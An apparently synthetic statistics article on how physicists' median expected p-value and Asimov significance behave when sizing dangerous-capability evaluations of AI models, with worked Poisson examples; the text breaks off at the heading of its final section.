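# Does the Median Expected p-Value Mislead When Sizing Dangerous-Capability Evaluations?

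## What do power and the expected p-value say about a planned evaluation?

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something that would raise the risk of severe harm, such as guiding a novice through producing a virus or breaking into a company's network on its own. Developers and government institutes run these tests before a model's release, and the results help decide which safeguards the model needs.

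A small test will usually miss a behaviour that occurs in only a few cases per thousand. A model that gives dangerous help in 5 cases out of 1,000, for example, has a 61% chance of getting through 100 prompts without giving any. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) warns that evaluations that draw few samples "may provide a false sense of security". *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) points out that users send a deployed model more queries, and more varied ones, than its testers did, so a behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still occur after release.

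Statisticians usually decide how many runs are enough by calculating power, the probability that the planned test will be significant if the model has the capability. Particle physicists, who also look for rare events among ordinary ones, often quote the median expected p-value instead, which describes how strong the evidence from a typical repetition of the experiment would be. Some physicists object to this measure because it can get worse when an experiment collects more data. Whether that objection matters for AI evaluations depends on how the two measures work. Both start from a count of events and a baseline to compare it with.

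### Events and baselines

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's capstone, lists automated assessments, expert red-teaming (in which specialists try to draw harmful output from the model) and human uplift trials as the main ways to evaluate misuse risk. For choosing a sample size, it helps to group evaluations instead by whether one trial is a prompt, a run by an AI agent, or a person.

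In a benchmark or red-team prompt set, the evaluators send the model many prompts and a grader, often another language model, marks each response as dangerous or not. Graders make mistakes. Write FPR for the share of harmless responses that the grader wrongly flags and TPR for the share of dangerous ones that it catches. The rate that the evaluators end up counting is then

$$\text{counted rate} = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \times \text{true rate},$$

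a relation that Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use to correct tests that rely on imperfect judges. A model with no dangerous behaviour at all still generates events at the rate FPR. This is the baseline rate: how often the counted event occurs without the capability of concern. It can be large. In a check of 500 responses reported in *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for audio-language models, the LLM judge flagged 43 of the 314 responses that human annotators had called safe, about 14%. The authors had stratified that sample, so the figure is no guide to typical traffic, but a baseline rate of 0.1% clearly needs a much stricter grader, or people who recheck every flagged response.

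Agents are models that work through a long task with tools, and evaluators set them the same task several times and count the successes. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes ten attempts by that Anthropic model at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The model finished three of them, and no earlier model had finished any. The natural baseline here is an older model's success rate. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes comparison with previously evaluated models as a common type of assessment. But a baseline of zero successes is uncertain. The runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, had none in ten runs, which at 95% confidence is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

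The third kind of trial is a person. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to work through tasks that model the synthesis of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the rest also had language models. Of the 76 with only the internet, 5 (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks, which is the baseline success rate without a model. A model's uplift is the difference that access to it makes to people's success. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team reports rarely include such a baseline, so they don't show how much a model adds to what a motivated person could do with a search engine.

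### From a count to a verdict

Suppose a team plans to send a model 1,000 prompts. It expects grader error alone to produce events at a baseline rate of 0.1%, and it assumes that a model with the dangerous capability would produce them at a rate of 0.5%. If the grader catches every dangerous response, the true rate of dangerous responses in the second case is about 0.4%, and false alarms make up the rest. The expected count, sample size times rate, is 1 event without the capability and 5 events with it.

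The count in any one evaluation will scatter around that average. If each of $n$ prompts independently produces an event with probability $r$, the number of events $k$ follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k} r^k (1-r)^{n-k}.$$

When $n$ is large and $r$ small, a simpler formula does almost as well. Put $\mu = nr$ for the expected count and substitute $r = \mu/n$. The product $n(n-1)\cdots(n-k+1)$ inside the binomial coefficient is then nearly $n^k$, which cancels the $n^k$ in the denominator, and $(1-\mu/n)^{n-k}$ is nearly $e^{-\mu}$. What remains is the Poisson distribution:

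$$P(k) = e^{-\mu}\,\frac{\mu^k}{k!}.$$

Under the Poisson approximation, sample size and rate matter only through their product, so 1,000 prompts at 0.5% behave like 10,000 prompts at 0.05%. The approximation is good here because the two formulas' probabilities for any set of outcomes never differ by more than $r$, which is at most half a percentage point. It is poor for most human trials, where success rates can reach tens of per cent. With 75 participants and a success rate of 40%, the Poisson formula gives a variance of 30 for the count, but the true variance is 18.

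Both formulas assume independent trials, which evaluators can easily miscount. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, each adapted to the last reply, has run only one trial. Kaur also cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported harmful output on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, so the card supports a rate per prompt but not the rate per response that users would encounter.

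Back to the 1,000 prompts. Say the team records some number of events and wants to know whether the baseline alone could explain them. The p-value is the probability, under the hypothesis being tested (the null hypothesis), of data at least as incompatible with it as those observed. Here the null hypothesis is "baseline only" and "more incompatible" means "more events", so the p-value is the chance of at least $k$ events at a rate of 0.1%. Physicists usually restate it as a significance, $Z$. Cowan, Cranmer and colleagues (2010), in *Asymptotic formulae for likelihood-based tests of new physics*, define this as

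$$Z = \Phi^{-1}(1-p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. In words, $Z$ is the number of standard deviations above its mean at which a normally distributed quantity would have an upper tail of size $p$. A larger $Z$ is stronger evidence. For the running example the binomial formula gives:

| Events recorded | p-value against the 0.1% baseline | Z | Chance of at least this many events at 0.5% |
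|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.264 | 0.63 | 96% |
| 3 | 0.080 | 1.40 | 88% |
| 4 | 0.019 | 2.08 | 74% |
| 5 | 0.0036 | 2.68 | 56% |
| 6 | 0.0006 | 3.24 | 38% |

Before the evaluation starts, the team fixes a significance level, alpha, which is the highest false-alarm probability it will accept. At the common choice of 5%, the critical count, which is the smallest number of events that makes the test significant, is four. Because events come in whole numbers, the test's actual false-alarm probability is 1.9% rather than 5%. Tests based on counts generally fall short of alpha in this way. *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values* (2026) states formally that when the null hypothesis is true, the ordinary p-value is stochastically at least as large as a uniform random number, so it falls below 5% no more than 5% of the time.

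The last column gives the power. If the model produces events at a rate of 0.5%, the chance of recording four or more is about 74% (73.6% binomial, 73.5% Poisson). About one in four evaluations of such a dangerous model would therefore give a non-significant result.

### Two forecasts from one table

Power and the expected p-value can be calculated before anyone sends a prompt, and they have to be, because by the time there are data the money has been spent. Physicists face the same problem with detectors that take years to build, and Cowan and colleagues describe the expected significance as a way to state the sensitivity of a planned experiment. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) build a theoretical model of AI testing around a similar worry, which is how likely testers are to miss a system that has crossed a danger threshold.

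A forecast is possible because the p-value is a random quantity. Repeating the same evaluation on the same model can change the count, and the p-value with it. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) explains that, under an assumed real effect, the distribution of p-values depends on the sample size and the size of the effect. A larger evaluation or a more dangerous model shifts the p-values towards zero.

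There are two obvious ways to summarize that spread in one number. Power is the probability that p will fall at or below a fixed threshold, here 0.05, and it is 74% in the example. The median expected p-value is the level that half of all repetitions would match or fall below. At a rate of 0.5% the median count is 5 events, so the median expected p-value is 0.0036 (0.0037 by the Poisson formula), or a Z of 2.68.

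Power and the median expected p-value come from the same curve. *A note on data splitting with e-values* (2020) states that the distribution function of the p-value under the alternative hypothesis is the power of the test as a function of its significance level. To find the power in the table, one starts from 5% in the p-value column and reads across to the last column. To find the median, one takes the highest count with at least 50% in the last column and reads left to the p-value column.

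The median is used instead of the mean partly because p and Z do not average consistently. The relation between them is curved, so the mean Z differs from the Z of the mean p-value, as Cowan and colleagues note. The median avoids this problem because converting p to Z keeps the repetitions in order, so the middle one stays in the middle. For this reason, they always use "expected significance" to refer to the median. The mean and median p-values can also differ widely. In the running example, the minority of repetitions with two events or fewer pull the mean p-value up to about 0.065, which would not count as significant.

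Both forecasts are only as accurate as the rates used to calculate them. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of participants with the internet alone would complete the core sequence, compared with 40.4% of those who also had language models. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give 90% power. The actual rates were 6.6% with the internet alone and 5.2% with language models as well.

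### Detecting a capability and ruling one out

The example so far is a detection evaluation, meant to show that a capability exceeds the baseline. Often the team wants the opposite: evidence that the model is safe enough to release. A rule-out evaluation is meant to show that a capability lies below a stated rate. Physicists have the same pair of aims under the names "discovery" and "exclusion", and Bhattiprolu, Martin and Wells (2020), in *Criteria for projected discovery and exclusion sensitivities of counting experiments*, lay out the two calculations side by side. Write $b$ for the expected count from the background (the baseline, in an AI evaluation) and $s$ for the extra events that a real signal would add. With Poisson counts,

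$$p_{\text{disc}} = \sum_{k=n}^{\infty} P(k \mid b), \qquad p_{\text{excl}} = \sum_{k=0}^{n} P(k \mid s+b),$$

where $n$ now stands for the number of events observed. In the running example $b = 1$ and $s = 4$.

Exclusion swaps the two hypotheses used in discovery. In a discovery test, the null hypothesis is that only background is present, and a high count is evidence against it. The planner forecasts the result by assuming that the signal is real. In an exclusion test, the null hypothesis is that the signal is present at the stated strength, and a low count is evidence against it, so the planner's forecast assumes background alone. Physicists conventionally require a Z of 5 for discovery, which is a p-value of about 3 in 10 million, but only a p-value of 0.05 for exclusion.

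People who evaluate AI models make the same distinction in different terms. Kaur separates power, which concerns detecting a difference between two models, from certification, which concerns putting an upper bound on one model's rate of harm. Feng and colleagues treat certification as exclusion, though they don't call it that. Their null hypothesis is that the model's failure rate is at or above the tolerated level, and the model passes only if the data reject it. The distinction matters to developers in practice. Zhang quotes Anthropic's February 2026 warning that clearly ruling out its next capability threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible".

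An evaluation can fail to detect a dangerous rate without ruling it out. With the 1,000 prompts, four or more events count as a detection. One event has a p-value of 0.04 against the dangerous rate of 0.5%, so a team that records one event or none can rule out that rate at the 5% level. A team that records two or three events has shown neither that the model is dangerous nor that it is safe. Three events, for example, have a p-value of 0.08 against the baseline and 0.26 against the dangerous rate.

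## Why can more data or less background lower the median expected significance?

In the running example, when a team raises its budget from 1,000 prompts to 1,100, the median expected p-value rises from 0.0037 to 0.0054, which is a worse forecast. The extra prompts can't have made the evaluation less informative, because the team could ignore the last 100 responses and have the evaluation it first planned.

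Bhattiprolu and colleagues object to the median expected significance mainly because it can fall when an experiment takes more data or reduces its background. They made this argument in a 2020 preprint, which a physics journal published in February 2021. In slides for a May 2021 talk on the work, Martin described the problem for experimenters, who work hard for more data or a cleaner detector and then see their expected significance go down.

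### From simulated repetitions to a median

The paper covers experiments that only count events, with Poisson means $s$ for the signal and $b$ for the background. The physicist simulates many repetitions, with the signal present for a discovery forecast and absent for an exclusion forecast, and calculates the p-value of each. The physicist must then reduce these p-values to one number. "There is no agreement on this step", Bhattiprolu and colleagues write, but the median is a common choice.

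The p-values themselves are uncontroversial. For Poisson counts, the sums that define them have exact closed forms:

$$p_{\text{disc}}(n,b) = \frac{\gamma(n,b)}{\Gamma(n)} = \frac{1}{(n-1)!}\int_0^{b} t^{\,n-1}e^{-t}\,dt,$$

$$p_{\text{excl}}(n,b,s) = \frac{\Gamma(n+1,\,s+b)}{\Gamma(n+1)} = \frac{1}{n!}\int_{s+b}^{\infty} t^{\,n}e^{-t}\,dt.$$

$\Gamma(n)$ is the gamma function, which equals $(n-1)!$ for whole numbers. The two-argument versions are the same integral restricted to part of its range: $\gamma(n,b)$ stops at $b$, and $\Gamma(n+1,s+b)$ starts at $s+b$. (The discovery formula holds for one event or more. With no events the p-value is 1.)

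The discovery p-value depends only on the observed count $n$ and the background $b$, not on the signal $s$. A stronger signal affects a discovery forecast only by making high counts more likely.

Forecasting the median for a single count requires no random simulation. Bhattiprolu and colleagues go through each possible count once and weight it by its probability, so their medians contain no sampling error. The jagged shape of the forecast curve therefore doesn't come from too short a simulation, and a longer one would only reproduce it more exactly.

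### Drift and jump

More data or less background can lower the median expected significance because events come in whole numbers. *Asymptotic results for the Poisson distribution of order k* (Mane, 2023) uses the standard definition of the median, which is the smallest value that the count has at least a 50% chance of being at or below. For a count, that value is always a whole number, so as the expected count grows smoothly, the median stays the same for a while and then rises by one.

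Mathematicians have worked out where the steps fall. Write $\alpha_n$ for the expected count at which the median moves from $n$ to $n+1$, which is the mean at which the chance of $n$ events or fewer is exactly one half. Choi (1994), in *On the medians of gamma distributions and an equation of Ramanujan*, proved that these points lie above $n + \tfrac{2}{3}$ and never above $n + \ln 2$ (about $n + 0.693$), and derived a series in powers of $1/n$. Its leading terms give

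$$\alpha_n - n \approx \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{8}{405n}\left(1 - \tfrac{40}{63n}\right).$$

Choi's theorem is about the gamma distribution, but the integral for $p_{\text{excl}}$ shows why it applies to Poisson counts. The chance that a Poisson count with mean $\mu$ is at most $n$ equals the chance that a gamma variable with shape $n+1$ exceeds $\mu$, so both chances are one half at the same $\mu$. The formula gives a median count that rises from 4 to 5 events at an expected count of 4.671 and from 5 to 6 at 5.670. In *Monotonicity of the difference between median and mean of gamma distributions* (2003), Alm proved that $\alpha_n - n$ always decreases as $n$ grows, from $\ln 2$ towards $\tfrac{2}{3}$, so the steps are almost exactly one expected event apart, however large the experiment.

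Between two steps, the median count is stuck at $n$ while the background keeps growing with the amount of data. In the integral for $p_{\text{disc}}$, a larger $b$ extends the range of integration, so the p-value has to rise. The slope is

$$\frac{\partial p_{\text{disc}}}{\partial b} = \frac{b^{\,n-1}e^{-b}}{(n-1)!} = P(n-1 \mid b),$$

which is always positive. When the median finally moves from $n$ to $n+1$, the tail sum loses its first term and the p-value falls at once by $P(n \mid b)$. Then the drift begins again. Plotted against the amount of data, the median expected p-value creeps up, drops, creeps up and drops. Plotted as a significance $Z$, the same curve slopes down and jumps up, and its shape is what gives the sawtooth its name.

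In the running example, going from 1,000 to 1,100 prompts raises the expected count under the dangerous rate from 5 to 5.5, but the median stays at 5 because counts are whole numbers. The expected count from the baseline alone rises from 1 to 1.1, which makes five events slightly less surprising, so the median expected significance falls. Adding prompts raises the expected number of false alarms immediately, but it raises the median count only once there are enough extra true events to move it to the next whole number.

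### Adding prompts to the running example

The table follows the running example through three teeth, with a baseline rate of 0.1%, a dangerous rate of 0.5% and Poisson counts. (The exact binomial formula shifts the jumps by a prompt or so.)

| Prompts | Expected events, baseline alone | Expected events, dangerous rate | Median count | Median expected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 934 | 0.934 | 4.670 | 4 | 0.0152 |
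| 935 | 0.935 | 4.675 | 5 | 0.0028 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 5.000 | 5 | 0.0037 |
| 1,100 | 1.100 | 5.500 | 5 | 0.0054 |
| 1,134 | 1.134 | 5.670 | 5 | 0.0062 |
| 1,135 | 1.135 | 5.675 | 6 | 0.0011 |
| 1,200 | 1.200 | 6.000 | 6 | 0.0015 |
| 1,333 | 1.333 | 6.665 | 6 | 0.0025 |
| 1,334 | 1.334 | 6.670 | 7 | 0.0005 |

As the evaluation grows from 935 prompts to 1,134, each added prompt raises the median p-value, which more than doubles over that range. The 1,135th prompt then cuts it by a factor of more than five, from 0.0062 to 0.0011, raising $Z$ from 2.50 to 3.05. That prompt only increases the chance of recording six or more events from just under 50% to just over. The median jumps because the p-value is 0.0062 for five events and 0.0011 for six, with no possible values in between.

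Each tooth is about 200 prompts wide because 200 prompts at a rate of 0.5% add one expected event. Comparing plans a full tooth apart shows the long-run trend towards stronger evidence, with the median p-value falling from 0.0037 at 1,000 prompts to 0.0015 at 1,200. But a planner who compares 1,000 prompts with 1,100 would see the median p-value rise, and one who compares 935 with 1,134 would conclude that the extra 199 prompts weaken the evidence.

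The sawtooth jumps in the median are still small compared with the scatter of real results. Bhattiprolu and colleagues plot a band around the median that runs from the 16% to the 84% point of the simulated counts. For 1,000 prompts at the dangerous rate, that band covers three to seven events, which correspond to p-values from 0.08 down to 0.00008. An evaluator who has allowed for this scatter won't notice the difference between 0.0037 and 0.0054 in any single evaluation. The difference matters when people use the forecast to choose between plans, because they then look only at which plan has the better forecast.

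### Removing background

More surprisingly, a lower background can also reduce the median expected significance. Suppose that the team sends 1,000 prompts, that the capability adds $s = 4$ expected events, and that the grader's false alarms add $b = 0.68$. The total is 4.68, just above the step at 4.671 where the median count rises from 4 to 5, so the median count is 5 and the median expected p-value is 0.0007. If the team then improves the grader so that it raises two fewer false alarms per 100,000 responses, $b$ falls to 0.66 and the total to 4.66. The median count drops to 4, and the median expected p-value rises to 0.0047, nearly seven times as large.

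The evaluation has barely changed. The chance of recording five or more events has gone from 50.2% to 49.8%, and four events are now slightly stronger evidence because the baseline is lower. But the median count has dropped from five to four. To get back to a p-value of 0.0007 with a median count of four, the team would have to cut $b$ from 0.66 to about 0.39, a reduction of roughly 40%.

The team could also get back to 0.0007 by making the evaluation worse. It could keep the better grader and add fake events to the count at random, at an average of one in every fifty evaluations. That restores the old background of 0.68, and the count then has exactly the distribution it had with the old grader, whether or not the model has the capability. Judged by the median expected p-value, this change is a large improvement. But the team could learn anything from the better grader that it could learn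 from the old one, so a measure that ranks the better grader lower can't be measuring how much the evaluation can reveal.

### How large are the teeth?

Bhattiprolu and colleagues plot the median expected significance against the background $b$ for signals of $s = 3$, 6 and 12 events. All of the curves are sawtooths, for both discovery and exclusion. As $b$ increases, the median falls along each tooth and then jumps up at the start of the next, even though more background should only lower it.

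The leaps shrink slowly as the background grows. For $s = 6$, the formulas give a leap in $Z$ from 3.81 to 4.35 when $b$ passes 0.67, and from 1.43 to 1.70 when $b$ passes 10.67. Even the smaller leap can change whether a plan looks acceptable. The median expected p-value is 0.073 with $b = 10.6$ and 0.046 with $b = 10.7$. A planner who wanted the typical result to be significant at the 5% level would reject the first experiment and approve the second, even though they differ only in that the second has more background.

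At large $b$, one event is also a smaller fraction of the total, so a small percentage error in the assumed background can move a plan from one end of a tooth to the other. Bhattiprolu and colleagues call the result "a sort of practical randomness". The curve is exact, but nobody knows the inputs well enough to say where on a tooth an experiment lies. This seems to me the critique's strongest practical point, and it holds whether or not the paradox is surprising.

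The teeth are larger for exclusion because its median falls on a smaller count, where one more event changes the evidence more. The median count is near $s + b$ in a discovery forecast, which assumes that the signal is real, and near $b$ in an exclusion forecast, which assumes that it is absent. With $s = 6$ and $b$ around 0.7, the discovery median steps from six events to seven and $Z$ changes by 0.55, while the exclusion median steps from zero events to one and $Z$ changes by 0.68. When $b$ is well above $s$, the two medians are close together and the teeth are similar in size, at 0.27 and 0.28 near $b = 10.67$.

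The sawtooth is most extreme when the background $b$ is exactly zero. A single event is then impossible without a signal, so its p-value is 0 and its significance is infinite. A repetition with no events has a p-value of 1, to which the paper assigns a significance of zero. The chance of no events is $e^{-s}$, which equals one half at $s = \ln 2$, or about 0.693, so the median expected significance jumps from zero to infinity at that threshold. For a grader that never raises a false alarm and a model that gives dangerous help at a rate of 0.5%, the threshold lies between 138 and 139 prompts. To plot a finite curve, Bhattiprolu and colleagues use $b = 10^{-6}$ instead. The median count is then 0 up to $s = 0.693$, 1 up to about 1.678, and 2 after that, and the corresponding significances are 0, about 4.75 and about 7.1. Exclusion has no such jump, because with no background and no signal every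 repetition records zero events, and the p-value is $e^{-s}$, which falls smoothly as $s$ grows.

All of these examples treat the background as known, but evaluators usually have to estimate a baseline rate from a limited sample. This uncertainty smooths the sawtooth without removing it. Bhattiprolu and colleagues model it with a control measurement, a separate sample that contains only background. If the control sample is $\tau$ times as large as the main one and yields $m$ events, the estimated background is $m/\tau$ with an uncertainty of $\sqrt{m}/\tau$. The sawtooth is still plain in their curves for a 20% uncertainty, which corresponds to $m = 25$. In the running example, that would mean checking about 25,000 responses from a model known to be harmless.

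Canonero and Cowan (2026), in *Discovery Sensitivity for a Counting Experiment with Background Uncertainty*, let both the main count and the control count vary at random. Each pair of counts has its own p-value, so many more p-values are possible, and this partly smooths out the effect of whole-number steps in the main count. The smoothing is weakest when the control sample is large, because the background is then almost fixed. Their simulated medians still show visible structure, which they attribute to the discreteness of the data.

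Changing the statistic doesn't help either, as long as the forecast still rests on a whole-number count. Bhattiprolu, Martin and Wells (2022), in *Statistical significances and projections for proton decay experiments*, found the same sawtooth in the medians of two alternatives to the p-value that are more cautious. They also found it in a forecast that skips the median and rounds the expected background to the nearest whole number. Some physicists instead state sensitivity as the weakest signal that an experiment has an even chance of detecting. Agostini, Benato and Detwiler (2017), in *Discovery probability of next-generation neutrinoless double-β decay experiments*, require a significance of at least 3 for detection. An even chance of reaching $Z = 3$ means a median $Z$ of at least 3, so whole-number counts would make this measure jump too, and Agostini and colleagues smooth out the jumps.

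### Can a stronger signal lower the median?

Bhattiprolu and colleagues also claim that, with $b$ fixed, the median expected significance can decrease as $s$ increases, but this doesn't follow from their formulas. The same claim appears in Martin's slides. If it were true, a more dangerous model could look harder to detect with the same prompts and grader.

For discovery, $s$ enters only through the distribution of the count. The chance of recording $n$ events or fewer changes with the expected count $\mu = s + b$ at the rate

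$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \mu}\,P(K \le n \mid \mu) = -P(n \mid \mu),$$

where $K$ is the count. This is always negative, so a larger $s$ makes every low outcome less likely, and the median count can stay the same or rise but never fall. At fixed $b$, a higher count always has a smaller p-value. The median expected significance is therefore a staircase in $s$, flat between the steps and higher after each one. For exclusion, $s$ has no effect on the simulated counts, which come from background alone. It appears only in the p-value, as the lower limit $s + b$ of the integral, and raising that limit makes the p-value smaller. The median exclusion significance rises smoothly with $s$.

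The paper's plots are consistent with this. The plot that varies $s$ at a fixed background of $10^{-6}$ shows a rising staircase. The plots that show a sawtooth against $s$ are meant to represent an experiment collecting data over time, so $b$ grows in proportion to $s$. For discovery, these plots use signal-to-background ratios of 2, 10 and 100, a range that includes the running example's ratio of 4.

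A version of the claim does hold for one of the statistics in the 2022 paper. That statistic is the probability of the observed count under background alone, divided by its probability under signal plus background:

$$\text{CL}_{\text{disc}} = \frac{P(n \mid b)}{P(n \mid s+b)} = \frac{e^{s}}{(1+s/b)^{n}}.$$

Smaller values of this ratio are stronger evidence for the signal. Unlike the p-value, the ratio depends on $s$ directly, and for a given count $n$ the evidence is strongest at $s = n - b$. With $b = 1$ and a median count of 5, that is $s = 4$, where the ratio is 0.0175. If $s$ rises to 4.67, the median count and the ordinary p-value stay the same, but the ratio rises to 0.0182. The forecast is slightly weaker because five events are now a little fewer than the signal model predicts.

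More data can lower the median discovery significance only because it adds background. If testers get better at eliciting a capability while the number of prompts and the false-alarm rate stay the same, the median expected significance rises or stays the same. If they add prompts, $b$ grows along with $s$, and the median expected significance falls until the median count increases to the next whole number.

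A very low baseline rate doesn't prevent this. When $b$ is small, the p-value for five events is roughly $b^5/120$. Going from 935 to 1,134 prompts raises the expected baseline count by 21%, whatever the baseline rate, so the p-value grows by a factor of about 2.6. With a strict grader, it might rise from one in a billion to 2.6 in a billion. That change is too small to matter in practice, but the p-value still rises when more data should lower it. Only a baseline of exactly zero removes the drift, and even then the jump at $s = \ln 2$ remains.

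## What have physicists used instead, and why do some keep the median?

Cowan and colleagues chose the median because the mean p-value doesn't convert to the mean significance. In the running example, with 1,000 prompts, $s = 4$ and $b = 1$, the mean significance is 2.56, but the mean p-value of 0.066 converts to a significance of only 1.51.

The median's sawtooth is easy to miss because physicists usually estimate the median with a smooth formula. *Pseudosignificances as figures of merit*, Vischia's review for a 2018 conference, describes this estimate as the most common definition of sensitivity in the design of experiments.

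### Estimating the median with a formula

The simplest estimate is $s/\sqrt{b}$. For large counts, the Poisson distribution is close to normal and background alone has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{b}$, so $s$ extra events lie $s/\sqrt{b}$ standard deviations above the background. For the running example, it gives a $Z$ of 4 and a p-value of about 0.00003, which is more than 100 times too small.

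Punzi (2003), in *Sensitivity of searches for new signals and its optimization*, gives a worse case. An experiment with 0.1 expected signal events and an expected background of 0.00001 scores about 32, while one with 10 expected signal events and an expected background of 1 scores only 10, even though the first experiment would record no events nine times out of ten. *Statistical Framework for Discovery Sensitivity and Majorana Mass Estimation* (2026) also warns against simple formulas of this kind at low counts, because they don't account for how discrete and lopsided the fluctuations are.

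Cowan and colleagues derived a better estimate from a likelihood ratio. Suppose an experiment records $n$ events, more than the background $b$. The Poisson mean that explains them best is $n$ itself, and the statistic

$$q_0 = 2\ln\frac{P(n\mid n)}{P(n\mid b)} = 2\left(n\ln\frac{n}{b} + b - n\right)$$

measures how much better that mean does than background alone. By a theorem of the statistician Samuel Wilks, $\sqrt{q_0}$ approximates the significance when counts are large. To forecast the median, Cowan and colleagues put the average count, $\mu = s+b$, in place of $n$:

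$$Z_A = \sqrt{2\left(\mu\ln\frac{\mu}{b} - s\right)}.$$

Physicists call the average result the "Asimov data set", after an Isaac Asimov story in which a single representative voter replaces the whole electorate. When $s$ is much smaller than $b$, the formula reduces to $s/\sqrt{b}$. For the running example, the full formula gives $\sqrt{2(5\ln 5 - 4)} = 2.85$, fairly close to the true median of 2.68.

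The formula has no steps, because adding prompts multiplies $s$ and $b$ by the same factor and $Z_A$ grows by the square root of that factor. Cowan and colleagues plotted it in 2010 beside medians from simulation. The simulated medians did show steps, which they attributed in one sentence to the discrete data.

### What the critics propose

Bhattiprolu and colleagues consider three replacements for the median. Two are averages over the possible counts:

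$$Z_{\text{mean}} = \sum_n P(n\mid s+b)\,Z\big(p_{\text{disc}}(n,b)\big), \qquad p_{\text{mean}} = \sum_n P(n\mid s+b)\,p_{\text{disc}}(n,b).$$

They find the mean $Z$ acceptable. It falls steadily as background rises, because it averages over all outcomes and a small change in the expected count shifts only a little probability from each outcome to the next. The mean depends on their convention of setting $Z$ to zero for a repetition with no events, where converting from p would otherwise give minus infinity.

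They advise against the mean p-value because unlucky repetitions dominate it. In the running example, the one in eight repetitions with two events or fewer account for about three quarters of the mean of 0.066. The mean p-value is the probability that an evaluation of a harmless model would record at least as many events as a separate, equally large evaluation of the dangerous one. Bhattiprolu and colleagues call it an "amusing fact" that discovery and exclusion have the same mean p-value. The two are equal because both describe the same comparison of two counts. The mean p-value therefore measures how reliably the evaluation would rank two models, but it gives little information about the evidence that a typical evaluation would produce.

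The replacement they prefer keeps the Asimov idea of using the average count but puts it into the exact p-value:

$$p^{A}_{\text{disc}} = \frac{\gamma(s+b,\,b)}{\Gamma(s+b)}, \qquad p^{A}_{\text{excl}} = \frac{\Gamma(b+1,\,s+b)}{\Gamma(b+1)}.$$

The gamma functions accept fractional counts, so nothing has to wait for the next whole number. Bhattiprolu and colleagues call the result the exact Asimov significance. For $s = 4$ and $b = 1$ the average count is exactly 5, so the discovery p-value is 0.0037 and $Z$ is 2.68, the same as the median. The two part as soon as the average is fractional:

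| Prompts | Median Z | Exact Asimov Z | Cowan and colleagues' Asimov Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 934 | 2.16 | 2.58 | 2.75 |
| 935 | 2.78 | 2.58 | 2.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.68 | 2.68 | 2.85 |
| 1,100 | 2.55 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| 1,134 | 2.50 | 2.88 | 3.03 |
| 1,135 | 3.05 | 2.88 | 3.03 |
| 1,200 | 2.97 | 2.97 | 3.12 |

The exact Asimov significance rises with each row of the table and stays between the top and bottom of the teeth. The older formula runs close to the tops, so it usually gives a higher significance than the median. The exact version also moves in the right direction when the grader improves. In the earlier example, reducing $b$ from 0.68 to 0.66 raised the median p-value nearly sevenfold, but it lowers the exact Asimov p-value slightly, from 0.00135 to 0.00124.

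But no evaluation can record 5.5 events. The exact Asimov p-value at 1,100 prompts, 0.0023, lies between the values for five and six events, so no repetition could produce it. It is a smooth index of sensitivity and doesn't measure how often any result will occur. Bhattiprolu and colleagues accept that there is no "correct" measure, since each definition answers a different question.

Their index also fails when the background is exactly zero, because any average above zero then gives infinite significance. If a model gives dangerous help 0.5% of the time and the grader never raises a false alarm, a test of ten prompts would have infinite expected significance but a 95% chance of recording no dangerous help.

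### The proton-decay forecasts

Bhattiprolu, Martin and Wells used the Asimov approach in their 2022 paper on proton decay. Some theories that unify the forces of nature predict that protons decay, but so slowly that a detector holding thousands of tonnes of material might see a handful of decays in a decade. For one type of decay, the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan has set a lower limit of $5.9 \times 10^{33}$ years on the lifetime. Forecasts for its successors therefore depend on very small expected counts.

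Some existing forecasts had a problem like the median's. According to Bhattiprolu and colleagues, the teams behind two planned detectors, DUNE and JUNO, calculated the upper limit they would set if they observed a fixed number of events, such as zero. With the method they used, that limit gets tighter as the expected background grows, so a noisier detector can appear more sensitive.

The 2022 paper replaces each count with its average, as the 2020 one did, but it no longer uses p-values. For discovery it uses the likelihood ratio $\text{CL}_{\text{disc}}$ described earlier. With the average count, this becomes

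$$\text{CL}^{A}_{\text{disc}} = \frac{e^{s}}{(1+s/b)^{s+b}} = e^{-Z_A^2/2},$$

where $Z_A$ is the significance from Cowan and colleagues' formula. The two groups are thus using the same likelihood ratio. Cowan and colleagues turn it into a significance with Wilks's theorem, while Bhattiprolu and colleagues treat the ratio itself as if it were a p-value, which is more cautious. In the running example the ratio is 0.0175, so $Z$ is 2.11 instead of 2.85.

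They changed statistic because the sawtooth had reappeared. Hyper-Kamiokande, another planned detector, will sort its events into several channels with different backgrounds. Calculating one p-value for all the channels requires adding up the probabilities of every combination of whole-number counts that looks at least as signal-like as the data. Events from channels with less background get more weight in judging how signal-like a combination is. A tiny change in one background can alter these weights enough to move a combination into or out of the sum. The Asimov p-value then jumps even though the average counts change smoothly, and more background can again raise the expected significance. A likelihood ratio does not require this sum. An AI evaluation that combined several categories of prompt, each with its own baseline rate, into one p-value would have the same problem.

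Bhattiprolu and colleagues also added a rule for experiments with almost no background. They forecast a discovery only if the expected signal is at least one event, which gives at least a 63% chance of recording an event. The rule is sensible, but they needed it because the Asimov substitution doesn't account for the chance of recording no events.

### The case for keeping the median

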